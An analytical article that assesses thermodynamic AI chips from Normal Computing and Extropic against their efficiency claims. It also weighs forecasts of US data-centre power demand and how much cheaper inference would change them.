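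The six-chip result doesn't test the best case for thermodynamic hardware, which is a model that needs noise at every step. The chips ran a flow-matching model, which is closely related to a diffusion model but, as Kamal and Pedram explain, follows a deterministic path from random noise to an image. Its governing equation has no noise term to account for the hardware's randomness, so the chips' noise was an error that had to be averaged out. This fits Coles's remark that averaging across chips improves the output.

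### Sixty-two times fewer cycles

The CIFAR-10 calculation was a hundred layers deep because it repeated a ten-layer network over ten steps. Normally, each layer is computed only after the one before it. On CN101, all the layers started from rough values and settled together, producing the same image in 62 times fewer clock cycles than running them in order.

That is a useful gain in speed, but it doesn't necessarily save energy. Suppose a layer needs one averaging period when it runs alone. A hundred layers in sequence take 100 periods, and a 62-fold reduction brings this down to about 1.6. But if all hundred layers are active for 1.6 periods, the circuits do about 160 layer-periods of work instead of 100, so they could use 60% more energy. However, a shorter run also saves some of the energy that the chip uses whether or not it is busy, such as leakage. Only a power measurement could show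 which effect is larger, and Coles didn't report one. He also didn't explain how six chips, with 1,536 variables between them, handled a hundred layers at once.

He also did not compare the chips with a GPU. The 62-fold figure compares a faster and a slower way of running the same network on CN101. A GPU calculates each layer directly, without averaging long streams of bits, so it could still be faster than CN101 in either mode.

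Kamal and Pedram designed stochastic and conventional versions of an image generator for superconducting circuits, which work at very low temperatures. For small images of clothing, the stochastic version needed 51 times fewer components but took 4,096 cycles per image, while the conventional one could finish an image every cycle. When both had the same limited connection to memory, the conventional version was only about three times faster. Stochastic computing can therefore be worthwhile where moving data is the bottleneck. But this was a design study, and the trade-off between component count and speed could be different in ordinary silicon.

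### From CN101 to a product

Normal Computing's August 2025 roadmap called for another chip, CN201, to run high-resolution diffusion models in 2026, before the video chip CN301 came out. Coles said at the time that CN101 would demonstrate key applications "this year", meaning 2025, but Normal published the image results in August 2026.

The company's product page still lists CN201 for 2026. The chip would have more than 1,000 variables and generate images like those in ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection than CIFAR-10. No announcement of the chip seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The page no longer gives a date for CN301, which was once due by early 2028.

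Coles didn't mention CN201 in his August 2026 essay. The in-memory analog design he proposed there is a much bigger change than adding variables to CN101. It would bring back the analog components that Belateche had given reasons for abandoning, along with problems such as mismatch in large arrays. CN101's results support the company's algorithms and its ability to design a working chip, but they are weak evidence that analog memory arrays will be accurate or efficient enough.

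Coles also wrote that Normal's current reference systems run models with up to 128 billion parameters. A model of that size would be far larger than anything CN101 has run. He didn't say what hardware the systems contain, how fast they are or how much power they draw.

ARIA, which has funded the project since October 2024, called working silicon a major step but "only an early signal". It said nobody yet knew whether the same behaviour would hold for other models and workloads, whether larger systems could keep useful signals, or when noise would begin to spoil the computation. ARIA has put another £50 million into its programme for a testing laboratory, which could give Normal somewhere to run independent comparisons. David Atienza, an engineer at the Swiss university EPFL, told Communications of the ACM that the field's main problem was creating "a complete and practical solution" for real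 use.

### The history of the thousandfold claim

Normal published its best-known figure before any test of its silicon. In the August 2025 announcement, the company described the architecture behind CN101 as "achieving up to 1000× energy consumption efficiency on targeted AI and scientific workloads" and said that benchmarking was about to begin. In the same announcement, Coles expected gains of multiple orders of magnitude from CN301, a chip still two years away. Tom's Hardware's *World's first thermodynamic computing chip reaches tape-out* nevertheless reported that the chip was achieving the thousandfold efficiency.

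By March 2026, ARIA was describing CN101 as the first step on a roadmap "targeting 1000x gains in energy efficiency". That month, SiliconANGLE's *Normal Computing raises $50M to tackle the soaring energy demands of AI* (2026) quoted Sbahi applying the thousandfold figure, previously attributed to a chip's architecture, to the company's chip-design software. He said the software was meant to bring custom chips to market twice as fast today and "over time, to enable 1,000-times gains in efficiency".

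None of these statements includes a baseline. To check the claim, a reader would need to know which GPU Normal had in mind, which model it would run, how accurate the answers had to be, and whether the total included memory and cooling.

In April 2025, Belateche estimated that other new chip designs might be 5 to 10 times better than GPUs for some uses, and said this wouldn't be enough as AI models grew. Normal's newer target range is 10- to 100-fold, so its low end equals the high end of his estimate for those rivals.

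### How Extropic's figures compare

Extropic, another thermodynamic-computing start-up founded in 2022, has advertised even larger savings. In October 2025 it announced a chip that it said could run generative AI with about 10,000 times less energy. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reported that the figure was a projection for future hardware generating small images of clothing. Extropic's researchers had measured an experimental chip that produces random bits, but had modeled and simulated the rest of the computer.

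Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) gives a smaller figure, a gain of "over 100x" compared with GPUs, for transformer-like models on the company's Z1 chip. This figure also appears to be modelled, because only a month before *Z1T* came out in September, *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) gave Z1's energy use as an estimate and its speed as something the chip "will" reach. Updating all of its roughly 250,000 nodes once would take about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, and the chip would do this one to ten million times a second. That is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per node update and 0.3 to 3 milliwatts in total, excluding the other electronics a working system needs.

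Extropic's design is closer than CN101 to the original thermodynamic idea, because it runs transistors at such low power that they behave randomly by themselves. But it is less flexible, because each node has only two states and 16 adjustable links. Belateche calculated that building a 32-bit variable out of two-state nodes takes 1,024 times as many links.

Both companies now claim smaller gains for transformer-type models than they once claimed for their hardware in general. The figures cover different tasks and measures, so they don't prove that either company has become less optimistic. But Amdahl's law gives a reason to expect smaller gains for these models. Extropic proposes leaving the dense matrix multiplications to GPUs or other digital processors, and its own chip can't reduce the energy those processors use, however efficient it becomes.

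## Whether AI faces an energy limit around 2030, and what better chips would change

### The demand figures

US data centres' electricity use is growing faster than Normal Computing's paper projected. Aifer and colleagues put it at about 200 TWh in 2023 and 260 TWh in 2026, citing a press release from the research firm Gartner (2024) that contains neither figure. The numbers match a forecast by the International Energy Agency (IEA), quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), except that the IEA gave 200 TWh for 2022. The IEA attributed the US growth to 5G networks, cloud services and state tax incentives, so the figures were weak evidence about AI even when they were new.

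Berkeley Lab now has better estimates, from Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They are lower for 2023 but higher for 2026:

| Year | Aifer and colleagues (TWh) | Smith and colleagues (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 | about 168 |
| 2024 | – | 192 |
| 2026 | 260 | about 302 |
| 2030 | – | 649 (range 521–843) |

On these estimates, consumption will have risen about 22% a year from 2023 to 2026, while Normal's figures implied 9%. The 2030 estimate would be 11.8% of US electricity, or an average draw of 74 GW. EPRI, a research institute that works with the power industry, projects a share of 9% to 17%, about 60% higher than it projected in 2024.

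At least one forecast has gone down. In 2024 Gartner expected AI servers to need 401 TWh in 2026, according to ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators*. Gartner (2026) now expects them to use about 175 TWh that year, 31% of the 565 TWh it forecasts for all the world's data centres. The two forecasts may count different servers, but such a large gap is a reason to distrust precise dates for an energy limit.

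Fast growth also doesn't show that power will run out. Smith and colleagues based their 649 TWh figure on expected equipment shipments and did not model limits on grid power, so it is the amount data centres would use if enough power were available.

### The 49-gigawatt shortfall

The shortfall that Sbahi cited in March 2026 matches one that the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast a month earlier in *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026). The bank predicted that US data centres could need 74 GW by 2028 and would lack access to about 49 GW of it.

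That would leave two thirds of the demand unmet, but the bank's headline figures exclude power that developers arrange without an ordinary grid connection. In November 2025 its analysts projected a shortfall of 44 GW before counting that power and roughly 13 GW after, as Investing.com reported in *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025). The headline figure rose to 47 GW in December, according to *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025), and had fallen to 38 GW by August 2026. Part of the fall may come from a change of period, because the December figure covered 2025 to 2028 and the August one starts in 2026. If these alternative power sources closed the same share of the gap as in the November estimate, about 11 GW would remain.

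The workarounds include gas turbines, fuel cells, former Bitcoin mines and sites next to nuclear plants. They can be quick, but they are expensive. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, while a grid connection takes five to seven years in some regions (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a site that makes its own gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, and turbines are in short supply. The agency expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

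AI companies can probably afford higher electricity prices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and cost $35 billion. At full load and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost just under $1 billion a year. Spread over five years, the $35 billion comes to $7 billion a year. Electricity is then about 12% of the combined cost, so doubling its price would raise that cost by the same percentage.

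Paying more doesn't remove every obstacle. In *Capital alone no longer clears a site*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that Morgan Stanley had warned that local opposition was now a material risk, one that grows disproportionately with the size of a project. Texas has ordered an audit of the data centres waiting for grid connections, and the bank expected the audit to delay projects but not to make demand collapse. Efficient chips could reduce the risk of opposition by letting a company do the same work at a smaller site.

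None of these forecasters describes a hard limit in 2030. Gartner's 2024 release predicted higher prices and years of shortages, with power constraining 40% of existing AI data centres by 2027. Morgan Stanley describes a gap that developers can partly close, at a cost. The IEA thinks bottlenecks make the fastest near-term growth less likely, but that demand could exceed its forecasts after 2030, the opposite of what we would expect if growth hit Sbahi's wall. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, thinks US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade and that supply will "probably" keep up.

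### Ten-thousandfold growth in training

Sbahi's figure for training runs is well above the historical trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years at that rate would give a 3,125-fold increase, and a 10,000-fold increase would take about 5.7 years.

Sbahi gave no source for the claim. It may come from Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. But by August 2025, when Sbahi made the claim, xAI had already trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the study's figure is only about 400 times that.

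The full 10,000-fold increase would need an extraordinary amount of power. If performance per watt rises 1.4-fold a year, it rises 5.4-fold in five years, so the power for a run of equal length still has to grow about 1,900-fold:

10,000 ÷ 1.4⁵ ≈ 1,900

A training run that draws 140 MW today would need about 260 GW, more than twice the average draw of all US industry in 2025. By comparison, Ostrovsky says the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled each year, which would mean a 32-fold increase in five years. Power has grown more slowly than compute partly because developers have trained models for longer.

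Developers would also run short of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 98-fold over five years. A training run that grew 10,000-fold in that time would need about 100 times its present share of new chips. Epoch AI argues that the whole build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue, which would require "dramatic economic changes" when the industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year. More efficient chips wouldn't solve the shortage unless they were also cheap and plentiful.

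### Whether AI progress is flattening

AI capabilities have not flattened since Sbahi said they were about to. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023, according to Globaia, and the record is now 174. In November 2026, 15 months after Sbahi's statement, Epoch AI still described the rise since 2024 as linear.

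Sbahi limited his claim to "today's energy budgets and architecture", and energy budgets have grown since. The IEA says reasoning, video generation and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. So some of the progress has probably come from using more energy per answer. That makes efficient inference more valuable, but the curve Sbahi described still hasn't appeared.

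### How fast digital chips are improving

Performance per watt has not plateaued so far, though Aifer and colleagues wrote of a future "as conventional scaling plateaus". Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, updated through September 2026, still puts the annual improvement at roughly 40%.

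Records for the largest data centre point to a similar rate of growth in compute per watt. Epoch AI found that the highest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The highest power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Compute has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so compute per watt has grown about 1.43-fold a year. Using 1.43 instead of 1.4 would lower the 1,900-fold figure for training power to about 1,700.

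Better transistors explain only part of this. In June 2026 IBM presented a sub-1-nanometre technology that stacks two layers of transistors. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported that it was up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021, which is at most 11% a year over five years. Aifer and colleagues are therefore right that shrinking transistors no longer brings the gains it once did, but chip designers have found other gains, such as those from lower-precision arithmetic and more specialised circuits. IBM hopes to start production within five years, so its technology may come too late to affect power demand in 2030.

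Digital chips aren't becoming efficient fast enough to offset growing demand. If the computing capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, the electricity needed to run each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold. Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that rising demand for computation more than cancels the efficiency gains. Normal's second premise is right about that, but AI would face an energy limit only if the power supply can't grow too.

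Continued progress also makes Normal's target harder to reach. Suppose the company's goal of a 10- to 100-fold gain refers to GPUs of August 2026. If GPU efficiency improved 40% a year, GPUs would be 3.8 times as efficient four years later, which would reduce Normal's advantage to between 2.6 and 26 times. Systems for running AI agents may be improving faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work.

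### What cheaper inference would save

Normal's chips are for inference, so even a perfect one would not reduce the power a training run needs, though it could free up power used elsewhere.

Amdahl's law applies to a fleet of data centres as it does to a program. Suppose inference uses two thirds of AI's energy, and new chips cut that part 1,000-fold:

total gain = 1 ÷ (1/3 + (2/3)/1,000) ≈ 3.0

The two-thirds figure is only an illustration, because the Deloitte projection that Coles cited is for compute, and the share of energy could be different. With the same share, chips that were ten times better would give a total gain of 2.5 times. Reaching Normal's old thousandfold goal rather than the bottom of its new range would therefore make little difference to total energy use.

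Smith and colleagues estimate the shares of power directly, using information from the research firm Omdia. They assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030. That would leave 80% for inference and raise the total gain to fivefold. But they expect AI servers to use only 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030, with the rest going to cooling, storage, networking and conventional servers. Inference servers would then use about 286 of the 649 TWh. If new chips eliminated nearly all of that, data centres would still need about 364 TWh, or around 325 TWh if the cooling for those servers fell in proportion, both above the 2026 estimate of 302 TWh.

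How long the saving would last depends on the growth of AI power:

| Growth in AI power | Time to cancel a threefold saving | Time to cancel a fivefold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Tripling in five years (IEA projection for 2025–2030) | 5.0 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% a year (AI-focused data centres in 2025, from the IEA) | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |
| Doubling every year (recent trend, from Ostrovsky) | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

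These times assume that operators replace every inference chip at once and that the remaining demand keeps growing at the old rate. But Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to last about five years, so replacement would be gradual. After that, growth in power demand would depend mostly on training, because even a large increase in inference would add little.

### Cheaper inference and greater use

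More efficient chips may also lead people to use more AI, which economists call a rebound effect. If the energy per answer falls tenfold and people ask for ten times as many answers, total consumption stays the same. Something like this has already happened on a large scale. The IEA says that energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, as more people used AI and took up more energy-intensive applications.

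The size of the rebound would depend on what Normal's chips cost. In the New Carlisle example, electricity was 12% of the total cost, so a chip that used almost no energy but cost as much as a GPU could cut the price of an answer by about 12% at most, which would hardly cause a surge in use. A chip that also made answers much cheaper could cause a large increase in use. Normal's current goal includes performance per dollar as well as per watt.

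If power is scarce, operators would probably use any power the chips saved, because under Huang's revenue equation an operator earns the most by using all the power it can get. The chips would then let operators produce more AI from a limited supply of electricity without reducing demand for it. Operators would also earn more from each gigawatt, which could make them willing to pay more for power.

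Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video generator, is a weak example of an energy problem. Coles compared its estimated peak cost of $15 million a day with its lifetime revenue of $2.1 million. TBPN Digest's *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung to build thermodynamic AI chips* (2026), a summary of an interview with Sbahi, made the same comparison without saying that the cost was a peak. Neither source gives the lifetime cost, which a proper comparison would need.

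The loss was probably still very large, because Sora's total revenue would have covered less than three and a half hours of costs at the peak rate. But if electricity made up 12% of the cost, as in the New Carlisle example, free electricity would have lowered the peak only to about $13 million a day. A chip that cut every cost 1,000-fold would have lowered it to $15,000 a day, and the same revenue would have covered 140 days. Sora's costs therefore show why a company might want much cheaper inference, though OpenAI could also have charged more or limited use.

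### What a forecaster should change

According to TBPN Digest, Normal aims to have its chips in production in 2030. Even if Normal meets that date, its chips give forecasters no reason to change their estimates of power demand before 2030, and they would come too late to ease the shortage Morgan Stanley expects by 2028. The effect in the first years would also be small. If the chips handled a tenth of inference and inference used 80% of AI's energy, total AI energy use would fall by about 8%. At the IEA's projected growth rate, rising demand would offset that saving in less than five months.

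Better chips would have a larger effect later, on forecasts of how much inference the world can run. Training could also benefit if operators gave it the power that inference no longer needed. With training at 20% of AI power, this could increase its power supply at most fivefold, about one year of growth at the current rate.

A delay would quickly reduce the value of Normal's chips. If GPUs keep improving by 40% a year, a tenfold lead over the GPUs of August 2026 would disappear by mid-2033, and a hundredfold lead by about 2040. The size of Normal's measured gain would therefore matter much more to a forecast if the schedule slips again.

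If thermodynamic chips fail, the power forecasts won't need correcting, because they don't include such chips. Smith and colleagues exclude technological breakthroughs from their scenarios, and Epoch AI's trends come from existing hardware.

A measured result would be a better reason to revise a forecast than another funding round or tape-out. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measures how many AI agents a system can run per megawatt while meeting targets for speed and response time. The test uses real coding tasks and measured power, and Normal could submit its hardware to it. If the hardware clearly beat the newest GPUs, that would justify raising forecasts of inference capacity, even before Normal could manufacture at scale.
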